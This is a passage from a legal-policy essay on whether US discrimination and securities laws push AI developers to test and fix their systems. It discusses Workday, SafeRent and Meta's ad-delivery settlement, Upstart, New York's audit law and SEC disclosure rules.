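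Chang argues that the end of deference to agencies should not weaken the theory, because the theory never depended on the EEOC. Title VII covers "any agent" of an employer but does not define the word. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in the common law, the law that judges have built up case by case, courts should presume Congress intended that meaning. The usual reference for the common law of agency is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary published by the American Law Institute. *Loper Bright* told courts to find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which in Chang's view makes the theory more secure because it leads courts to the *Restatement* for the meaning of "agent".

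This part of the argument is convincing because Lin's 2024 order relies on the text of the statutes and earlier court decisions, and does not defer to the EEOC in its reasoning on agents. The argument is weaker on the *Restatement*'s requirements. Under the *Restatement*, a person or company is an agent if the principal, here the employer, agrees to the arrangement, the agent agrees to it or does the work, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Workday's contracts and its service to employers plausibly satisfy every requirement except control. An employer cannot tell how Workday's model arrives at a score, so it is hard to see how the employer controls it.

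Chang argues that agency depends on whether the principal has a right to control the agent, even if the principal rarely uses that right. An employer using a vendor's system can turn features off, change their settings, audit the results, override a recommendation or cancel the contract. The *Restatement* also recognizes agents whose professional judgment the principal has no right to direct. For instance, a client cannot dictate a lawyer's legal reasoning, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for cases where the employer keeps formal authority while the vendor's system makes the moment-to-moment decisions.

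But nearly every customer has most of these powers over nearly every supplier. An employer can also cancel its email service or change the settings, and Lin gave email as an example of a product whose provider is not an agent. Under the *Restatement*, a principal should also be able to give the agent further instructions as the work goes on. A client can do that with a lawyer, but it is less clear that one employer among the more than 11,500 organizations using Workday's software can have the underlying model changed.

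Lin's own reasoning adds to the problem by treating a lack of tight control as a reason to hold the vendor liable, while the common-law definition of an agent requires some control. Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin distinguished the case partly on the ground that employers tightly control their supervisors, whereas nobody had alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled Workday. Lin's reasoning is compatible with the common-law definition if a small amount of control is enough. Chang cites a 2020 decision of the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that an agency relationship needs only minimal control, far less than an employer has over an employee.

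A court could also skip the *Restatement* and ask only whether the employer delegated a traditional function, as Lin did, which would make control matter much less. But that test comes from appeals courts whose decisions do not bind the Ninth Circuit, and it is not obviously the common-law meaning that *Darden* calls for. Workday also weakens its own argument that it is not its customers' agent when it insists that they configure its features and make every decision, because that attributes more control to them.

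California's October 2025 regulations remove the difficulty for claims under state law. They define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercises, including through an automated decision system, and they do not mention control. The state completed the regulations after Lin's order, and the plaintiffs wrote their latest complaint to fit that order, so the three are hardly independent, though Chang presents them as separately reaching the same conclusion.

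### Laws that do not depend on who the defendant is

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race. That wording does not limit who can commit the violation. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, rental applicants in Massachusetts who paid partly with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a company that sells tenant-screening scores to landlords. They alleged that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and ignoring that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. SafeRent replied that the proper defendants were the landlords, who made the decisions.

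In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed against SafeRent. The tenants had to connect the score to the loss of the apartment, but they did not have to show that SafeRent was the landlord's agent or that the landlord controlled the scoring formula. This may be the more worrying route for a developer, because a contract cannot change a score's effect on an applicant. Like the ruling in *Mobley*, this one decided only that the claim could go forward. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders, so the court never ruled on whether the scores were discriminatory.

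Applicants have also sued under laws that are not about discrimination. In January 2026, a group sued Eightfold AI, which ranks job candidates for employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute. They allege, according to HR Dive, that Eightfold compiled reports on them from unverified outside sources without their knowledge or consent. The federal act applies directly to companies that compile such reports, so the plaintiffs don't have to argue that Eightfold acted as the employers' agent. But the rights it gives them concern the accuracy and use of a report, and Eightfold could comply fully while its rankings still favored one group.

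### From a scoring tool to a general-purpose model

Workday sells its software for hiring and says so on its website. The developer in the earlier example sells access to a general-purpose model, and the employer decides to rank applicants with it. Whether that developer is the employer's agent depends on which part of the test a court emphasizes.

If a court looks only at what the software does, the model is more like Workday's product than like a spreadsheet. An employer that uploads 500 résumés and asks for the best 20 has left most of the judgment to the model. Chang would ask how much weight the employer gives the output in practice. Recruiters who almost always follow the model's recommendations have handed over the decision, even if they are free to ignore those recommendations.

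The claim is weaker if a court asks instead what the employer and the developer agreed to. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model to hire, and a company can hardly agree to screen applicants without knowing it is doing so. Chang draws a comparison with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won. A journalist had received false statements from ChatGPT and recognized within about an hour and a half that they were wrong. In Chang's reading, the journalist chose the prompt, judged the answer and remained the decision-maker. The comparison fits a recruiter who reads every ranked résumé, but it helps little when the employer automatically rejects everyone ranked below twentieth.

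A specialized vendor will often stand between the model's developer and the employer. A startup that builds a recruiting product on the general-purpose model, writes the instructions and sells the rankings to employers is in much the same position as Workday, and the developer is one step further from the employer. The developer's position is closer to Workday's if it sells a recruiting version itself or helps an employer tune the model to pick candidates. Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the furthest removed. Chang would not treat them as agents, because the employer has no arrangement for them to act on its behalf. The theory thus gives developers a reason to stay out of hiring, even though the developer may be the only company able to find and fix a bias inside the model.

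This analysis does not cover a user who asks the same model about pathogens. An agent is liable under Title VII because the employer already had a duty not to discriminate and delegated part of its work to the agent. A user making a weapon has not delegated any function that anti-discrimination law regulates, so the developer cannot take on a duty under that law by helping. A closer parallel is Mobley's separate claim that Workday aided and abetted discrimination under California law. Lin dismissed that claim in 2024 because, as Cooley explains, Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew its customers were discriminating. A developer with millions of anonymous users will seldom know what any one of them intends.

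### Colorado's attempt at an express duty

Colorado's legislature tried to avoid these arguments by naming developers in the statute. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, housing, credit, education, health care or similar matters. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, would not have had to prove that the developer was an agent or that its customer controlled the system, and could have acted without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue.

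Developers also had to tell their customers what data had gone into a system, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. If they learned that a system had caused discrimination, they had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. A developer that met these requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company could therefore have done much to satisfy the conduct duty by producing the right documents, although having to describe its tests would have given it a reason to run some.

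The duty applied only to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". It would have covered a hiring product like Workday's with little dispute. But the maker of a general-purpose model could have argued that it never intended or agreed to the model's use in hiring, so the express duty would have left much of the same uncertainty as the agent theory.

Colorado never enforced any of this. The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and the developer xAI challenged it in court. In May the state replaced the law with SB 26-189, which drops the duty of reasonable care but still requires developers to disclose information such as intended uses and known limitations to the companies that use their systems. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the rules to implement it were still pending in early December 2026.

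Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still apply. A developer selling a screening tool in Colorado must soon explain the tool to employers, but any pressure to make it fair will come from those statutes and from court rulings like those in *Mobley*. Employers will also pass on some of that pressure through contracts. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to check what their vendors promise about bias testing, whether they allow audits, and who pays if an applicant sues. An employer with enough bargaining power can demand tests that neither the old Colorado law nor the new one expressly requires.

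## What firms changed because of discrimination law

Pressure from court rulings and customers' contracts improves safety only if developers change their systems. The best-documented change is in how Meta delivers housing ads. It followed a case under the Fair Housing Act, which also let tenants sue SafeRent without showing that the company was the landlord's agent.

### Housing ads on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses who may see an ad, and Meta's software then picks which of those people see it. In August 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint alleging discrimination in both steps. In 2019, Meta, then named Facebook, tried to fix the first step when it settled a separate suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance. For housing ads, it removed targeting options that described or related to protected groups. It also modified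 a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside audit that found that demographic bias persisted in the modified tool. This is not surprising, because if a landlord's tenants are mostly white, users who resemble them in other ways will tend to be white too.

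The Justice Department took over HUD's case and filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day in June 2022. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied liability but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system to correct the second step, ad delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was about half a minute of its revenue and the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed.

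The evidence that the law caused this change is strong. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the new system as part of the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice said this was the first time Meta had agreed to change its delivery algorithms for housing ads in response to a civil rights suit. If the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets, the settlement would have become void and the government could have sued again, so Meta also had a reason to finish the work. Journalists and academics had been publishing evidence of skewed delivery for years, which probably helped bring about the case, but Meta rebuilt its delivery system only under the settlement.

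### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It is designed to make the mix of people who see a housing ad, by sex and race, similar to the mix of people who could have seen it. The system counts impressions, meaning each time an ad is shown to a person.

1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for housing ads that advertisers have failed to label.
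2. Meta estimates the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Users who see more ads count for more.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta counts its impressions by group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the race counts to protect individual users.
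4. Meta compares the two distributions and calculates the ad's variance.
5. Whenever the ad competes with others for a place on someone's screen, the VRS can raise the ad's bid, which makes it more likely to win, or leave the bid alone. In some versions it can also lower the bid.
6. The new impressions change the counts, and the process repeats.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

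variance = ½ Σ |eᵍ − dᵍ|

Here eᵍ is group g's share of the eligible audience's impressions and dᵍ is its share of the ad's impressions. Suppose the eligible shares for an apartment ad are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the actual shares are 12%, 18%, 60% and 10%. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience.

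*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers trained the software that adjusts bids. They rewarded it for impressions that went to underserved groups and penalized it for impressions that went to overserved ones. The software receives a numerical summary of the person about to see the ad and information about which groups the ad has underserved so far, but not the person's race or sex. It can steer ads toward a group only if the summary carries some indication of who belongs to that group, so the VRS corrects disparities with the same kind of proxy that can cause them.

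### The targets and the reviewer

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. The targets set the share of housing ads whose variance must stay below 10%, and the share that must stay below 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares them with what Meta achieved from May to August 2024:

| Measure | Ads with at least 300 impressions: required | Achieved | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: required | Achieved |
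|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the targets allow up to 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit for race.

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the independent reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results from totals Meta supplied and got identical figures. It also ran artificial data through Meta's method and found that the results could change with the privacy noise, the sampling of users and the cutoff for assigning someone to a racial group. In the real data, some samples were too small, and the calculation omitted some impressions, such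 as those where Meta did not know the user's sex. Guidehouse concluded that these gaps were too small to change the overall result.

Guidehouse's review was a better check on Meta's calculations than on the data behind them. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal records, ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

### What outsiders found

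Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying ads. They could not run a housing ad without the VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to label such ads. So they ran ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and college courses, twice each, once labeled as housing and once unlabeled. They ran 36 pairs, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours.

Without the VRS, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the VRS, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was usually small even without the VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results of the VRS ads themselves, which probably makes those ads look closer to the target than they were, but the drop by race was still large and consistent.

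With the VRS on, however, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. The losses therefore came from Meta's design, and fairer delivery did not require them.

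Their most useful result for judging the law's effect came from job and credit ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to both, but the settlement's targets covered only housing. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label with three audiences. When the ad was labeled as housing, the people it reached were about 43% to 44% Black. When it was labeled as a job or credit ad, they were 55% to 60% Black, close to the 60% to 65% without the VRS. One ad and three audiences are a small sample, and Meta may have had technical reasons for the difference. But with the same company, software and ad, the system worked much better where Meta had a binding target.

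### The end of the agreement

The agreement was to last four years, until June 27, 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no early termination. However, the U.S. Department of Justice seems to have stopped publishing compliance reviews well before the agreement was due to end. Meta owed a compliance report every four months, but the department's page on the case lists only five reviews, the last from October 2024 with a revision that December. In January 2026, the department's page for compliance updates was still dated January 2025. Guidehouse may have kept reviewing Meta without the department posting the results, or the reviews may have lapsed.

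It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS now that the settlement no longer requires it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page for advertisers still listed housing as a special category in August. This is weak evidence that the VRS is still running, because the older limits on targeting also apply to that category.

### SafeRent, iTutorGroup and Earnest

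In a 2024 settlement, the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to stop giving landlords scores for applicants who use housing vouchers, nationwide, for five years. It can bring a score back only if an independent organization acceptable to the plaintiffs validates it. Landlords still receive the applicant's records and decide for themselves. The settlement clearly caused this change, but nobody has published data showing whether voucher holders now find apartments more easily.

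Other screening companies seem to have concentrated on accuracy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed three of them for a July 2025 report. One let applicants review their information and add comments before applying, and all three said they corrected errors that renters or owners reported. Those steps resemble what the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, and the federal government had sued several screening companies under that law. A sample of three is too small to prove much, but it is consistent with the idea that companies follow rules that are specific and enforced. HUD had issued guidance in 2024 on how the Fair Housing Act applies to screening with AI, but removed it from its public website by February 2025.

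iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online, is a weaker example. The EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified applicants in all. One applicant discovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, adopt anti-discrimination policies, train its staff and stop asking applicants for their birth dates. But it had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so most of these promises would matter only if it started again. The alleged rule was also explicit. Removing it required none of the statistical testing that a trained model needs.

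The settlement with Earnest, a student lender, comes closer to a duty to test. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to set up written controls over its models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. It had dropped some of the disputed practices years earlier, so the settlement led to the testing program but not to every change in the models. Massachusetts enforced disparate-impact rules against an AI lender after the federal government had begun to pull back from enforcing them.

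### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart, whose models help banks decide on personal loans, accepted outside reviews without being sued. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart's platform offered a costlier loan to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Senators began asking questions. That December Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

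Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants. It also found a potential less discriminatory alternative that would narrow the gap, but Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on whether that model was accurate enough. Relman Colfax proposed treating two models as equally accurate if the difference in their accuracy was within the measurement's statistical uncertainty. Upstart objected that even a small loss of accuracy could cost its lenders money.

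Suppose the existing model scores 0.740 on a measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.005, and the fairer one scores 0.737. Under the firm's approach, the two are equally accurate and the lender should switch, while under Upstart's approach, the fairer model is less accurate and the lender may keep the existing one. Regulators have never settled how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up for a fairer model, and the agreement did not require Upstart to adopt the monitor's choice. The monitorship ended with the two sides at an impasse.

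The question these reviews examined, whether a fairer model would serve the lender equally well, came from discrimination law. The law's effect on the result is less clear, because Upstart was also responding to bad publicity and to senators, and it kept the right to make the final decision.

### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year and to publish a summary of the audit. The law should have produced a great deal of testing if legal pressure worked mainly by making companies look at their own numbers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used such a tool.

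The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, has concluded that it is exempt, or uses no AI. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The city did little to find out. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed its enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

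Employers in New York also have an incentive not to publish their audits. A published audit with a bad result can help rejected applicants sue, while the fine for failing to publish runs from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The city has seldom sought that fine, and the law does not require employers to fix anything an audit finds. Meta was under more pressure to change because it faced one well-resourced opponent, a court order and numerical targets.

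### Developers of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models also test for bias, but they do not cite discrimination law as a reason in their published explanations. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models it released in May 2025 includes results from a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's researchers changed the user's name and compared ChatGPT's answers. Both companies treat these tests as part of making a model safe and useful.

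An earlier Anthropic paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), is closer to what a court would care about. Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model make 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, such as whether to approve a loan, while they varied the person's age, race and sex. They found that the model favored some groups, and that telling it in the prompt that discrimination is illegal reduced the differences. But they presented the work as a way for developers and policymakers to anticipate problems, and did not suggest that a legal duty had prompted it.

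A company might test for discrimination on its lawyers' advice and never say so, since the results could become evidence against it. Discrimination law may therefore be having an effect that the public record doesn't show. But the record contains no case in which a regulator or court made a developer change a general-purpose model, so the Meta settlement has no known counterpart for such models. This is roughly what one would expect while no court has decided whether the developer of a general-purpose model is liable for its customers' hiring.

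### Compliance on paper

Critics of this approach say companies learn to satisfy the rule without fixing the problem. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that employers respond to civil rights law with policies, training and complaint offices, and that courts come to accept these as evidence of fair treatment whether or not they work. On this view, courts could come to accept an AI company's bias audit in the same way, even if it did nothing to reduce bias.

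A version of this criticism applies to the Meta settlement. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi 2025), written for the nonprofit Upturn, argues that Meta could meet its targets without helping anyone. The targets count impressions, not people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Meta could also comply by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women.

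An ad with a thousand impressions also counts as much toward the targets as one with a million. Imana and colleagues, whose research Ebadolahi relies on, estimated from a sample of political ads that if Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, which the 10% target for race would allow, almost 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. Neither Ebadolahi nor Imana and colleagues show that Meta did this. Guidehouse's job was to check whether Meta met the targets, which would not have revealed it.

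These are good objections to the targets, but they do not show that targets are useless. Counting people, weighting ads by size and forbidding a fall in total exposure would deal with most of them, and Ebadolahi recommends changes of this kind. The experiments also found that disparities fell, which a symbolic program would not have achieved. The criticism applies much better to Local Law 144, where an employer can comply fully by publishing a bad result and continuing to use the tool. The most important factors seem to be whether the company has to reach a particular outcome and whether someone outside it can check.

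### From biased ads to dangerous requests

Some of the measures required of Meta could help prevent catastrophic misuse. Meta had to monitor a system in use instead of testing it only once before release. An outside reviewer could request the information needed to verify compliance. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and the remedy, and after two misses in a row the government could begin a dispute process that might end in court. A developer could manage its defenses against weapons requests in the same way, by measuring how often testers get past them, having an outside firm verify the results and recording how it responded to each failure.

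Meta's measure, a difference between groups of people, does not apply to AI safety, and neither does its tolerance for failure. A housing program can accept 19% of ads missing a limit because one skewed ad does little harm and the next can make up for it. An AI developer cannot make up for one successful request for help with a weapon by refusing the next thousand. Meta also gets feedback on an ad within hours, whereas a developer may learn only after an attack that its safeguards failed.

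Meta's record makes it doubtful that these habits would spread without legal pressure. Meta already had the software, staff and reviewer for housing ads, and job ads pose nearly the same problem, yet the VRS did much less for an ad labeled as a job offer. Going from fairness in housing ads to preventing the misuse of biological weapons is a far bigger step than going from housing ads to job ads. There is no public sign that Meta, or any other company discussed here, has turned a fairness program into a safeguard against weapons misuse.

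Outside checking would also be harder. Imana and colleagues could test Meta's system with $20 ads and publish everything they found. Testing whether a model gives real help with a pathogen requires biologists who can judge the answers, and publishing a method that got past the safeguards could help others bypass them.

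## What securities law makes a company tell investors

Securities law governs what a company tells the people who buy and sell its shares. Meta changed its ad delivery because the government could take it back to court over the results, but securities law gives neither investors nor the SEC that kind of control over a company's products.

### No general duty to speak

The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the broadest federal rule on what companies tell investors, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. The rule does not prohibit silence, so a company can withhold some information that investors would like to know.

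The Supreme Court settled this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is usually about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ship fuel, effective in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining. Its shares fell about 41%, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued over the silence.

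The Court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a private suit under this part of Rule 10b-5, even when another SEC rule required the company to disclose the fact. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Lower courts had already allowed companies to stay silent about merger talks. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2018) describes a Tenth Circuit ruling that an energy company did not have to disclose its talks with a competitor because it had said nothing inconsistent with them.

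Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen more contagious. If the developer has said nothing about the model's safety or knowledge of biology, Rule 10b-5 does not require it to disclose the result. But if it announces that the model passed its safety tests and omits the biology test it failed, it has told a half-truth.

Investors who sue over a half-truth must also prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a financial loss. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school materials, compares these elements to those of ordinary fraud. Because shareholders must prove a loss, they usually have no case until the truth comes out and the share price falls, which for a catastrophic risk may be after the catastrophe. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money,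 so it can act earlier.

### Raising money privately

Rule 10b-5 also applies to the shares of private companies, which do not file annual reports with the SEC. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraud for raising more than $700 million while exaggerating what its machines could do. A private AI developer that lied to its investors about safety testing would face the same kind of case.

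Beyond that, private companies have to tell investors little. They usually raise money under exemptions that let them sell shares to wealthy people and institutions without providing any prescribed information. A large investor can bargain for reports on safety, but the public will rarely see them. Employees get some protection under the SEC's Rule 701, which requires a company that sells them more than $10 million of securities within a year to give them financial statements and an account of the investment's risks.

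Investors in private companies also find it harder to sue. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that shareholders in a public company had relied on its false statements, on the theory that the market price reflects the company's public statements. Shares in a private company have no such price, so an investor generally has to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

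### Selling shares to the public

Companies first face a substantial duty to volunteer information when they file a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of the form's contents come from a set of disclosure rules called Regulation S-K. These rules also govern the reports companies file later, as the Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains. Two items in Regulation S-K matter most for AI safety.

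Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any company. A developer should therefore go beyond saying that people may misuse AI, and explain, for instance, that an attack traced to its model could lead to lawsuits, bans on the product and the loss of major customers.

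Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too remote to qualify. Item 303 would more easily cover a new law that will force the developer to buy expensive safeguards, similar to the sulfur limit that was going to affect Macquarie.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors enforce these duties. They can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement or a half-truth, or if it omits a material fact that the rules required. In *Macquarie*, the Court relied on the fact that Congress had expressly covered such omissions in section 11, while neither Congress nor the SEC had done so in the general fraud rules. Under section 11, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, and the company can reduce them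 by proving that the shares fell for some other reason.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, but they can defend themselves by showing they made a reasonable investigation. This gives them a reason to question a developer's safety staff and read the test results before the offering. But the investigation concerns the accuracy of the filing, so if the results are alarming, the developer can solve the legal problem by rewriting the filing.

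### Reporting after the offering

Once public, a company repeats its risk factors in an annual report and updates them each quarter if they change materially. Under Item 106, the annual report must also describe the company's processes, "if any", for managing material cybersecurity risks and explain how its board and managers oversee those risks. The words "if any" mean that a company without such processes can comply by saying so, which is far from a duty to adopt them.

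Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events, has the shortest deadline. A company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorized event on a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would qualify. If a customer got the model to explain how to alter a virus, that probably would not qualify, because the developer's systems would be intact and its data secure.

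These rules come closest to imposing a safety duty by requiring public companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures that get important information to the executives responsible for the filings. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, nearly $500,000 for lacking them. Its security staff had found a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but when senior executives made public statements about the exposure months later, they did not know that staff had already found the flaw. A listed AI developer likewise needs a way to get its safety testers' findings to the people who write its filings, but the rule does not require it to run any particular test.

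### Proposed changes at the SEC

The SEC is reviewing all of Regulation S-K. In January 2026, its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on how to stop requiring companies to disclose immaterial information (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In a speech the next month, he said the rules should be based on financial materiality (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, 2026).

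Several proposals to reduce disclosure followed. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The new half-yearly form would still include material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. On May 19 the SEC proposed extending its lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Proposes Significant Public Offering Reforms* (2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

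None of this seems to have changed Items 105, 106, 303 or 1.05 by early December 2026. Many of the recent proposals were not yet final in mid-November, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes withdrawing rules that the SEC adopted in 2024 but that never took effect. Those rules would have required companies to report on climate risks, where much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The SEC is therefore unlikely to write a similar rule for AI catastrophes.

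Private enforcement may weaken too. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's public offering over a clause requiring shareholders to arbitrate securities claims. State law may still bar such clauses, but a valid one could keep investors from bringing a class action under section 11 or Rule 10b-5.

### What counts as material

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In other words, it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Supreme Court set this standard for shareholder votes in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) and extended it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic*. The Court rejected a looser test covering any fact an investor *might* consider important, because it feared that companies worried about liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche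 of trivial information".

*Basic* concerned merger talks that might have failed. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was holding such talks. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering, whose representatives had been meeting with Basic's since 1976. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude for the company. It agreed with an earlier decision that talks about buying out a small company can become material early, while the deal is still likely to collapse, because the deal would end that company's existence.

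Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.75 trillion and there is a 0.1% chance that someone will use its model in an attack that destroys the company. The expected loss to shareholders is the probability multiplied by the value at stake:

0.001 × $1.75 trillion = $1.75 billion

The result is the same whether the attack kills a hundred outsiders or a million, because shareholders lose the value of their shares in either case and cannot lose more. The table adds two other invented events for comparison.

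| Event | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Loss to shareholders if it happens | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that destroys the company | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion |
| Attack that destroys the company | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion |
| Attack that nobody traces to the model | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 | None | None |
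| Rival product that cuts the share price by 10% | 5% | None | None | $175 billion | $8.75 billion |

On these numbers, the rival product matters five times as much to shareholders as either attack that destroys the company. An attack that nobody traces to the model does not matter to them as owners of this company.

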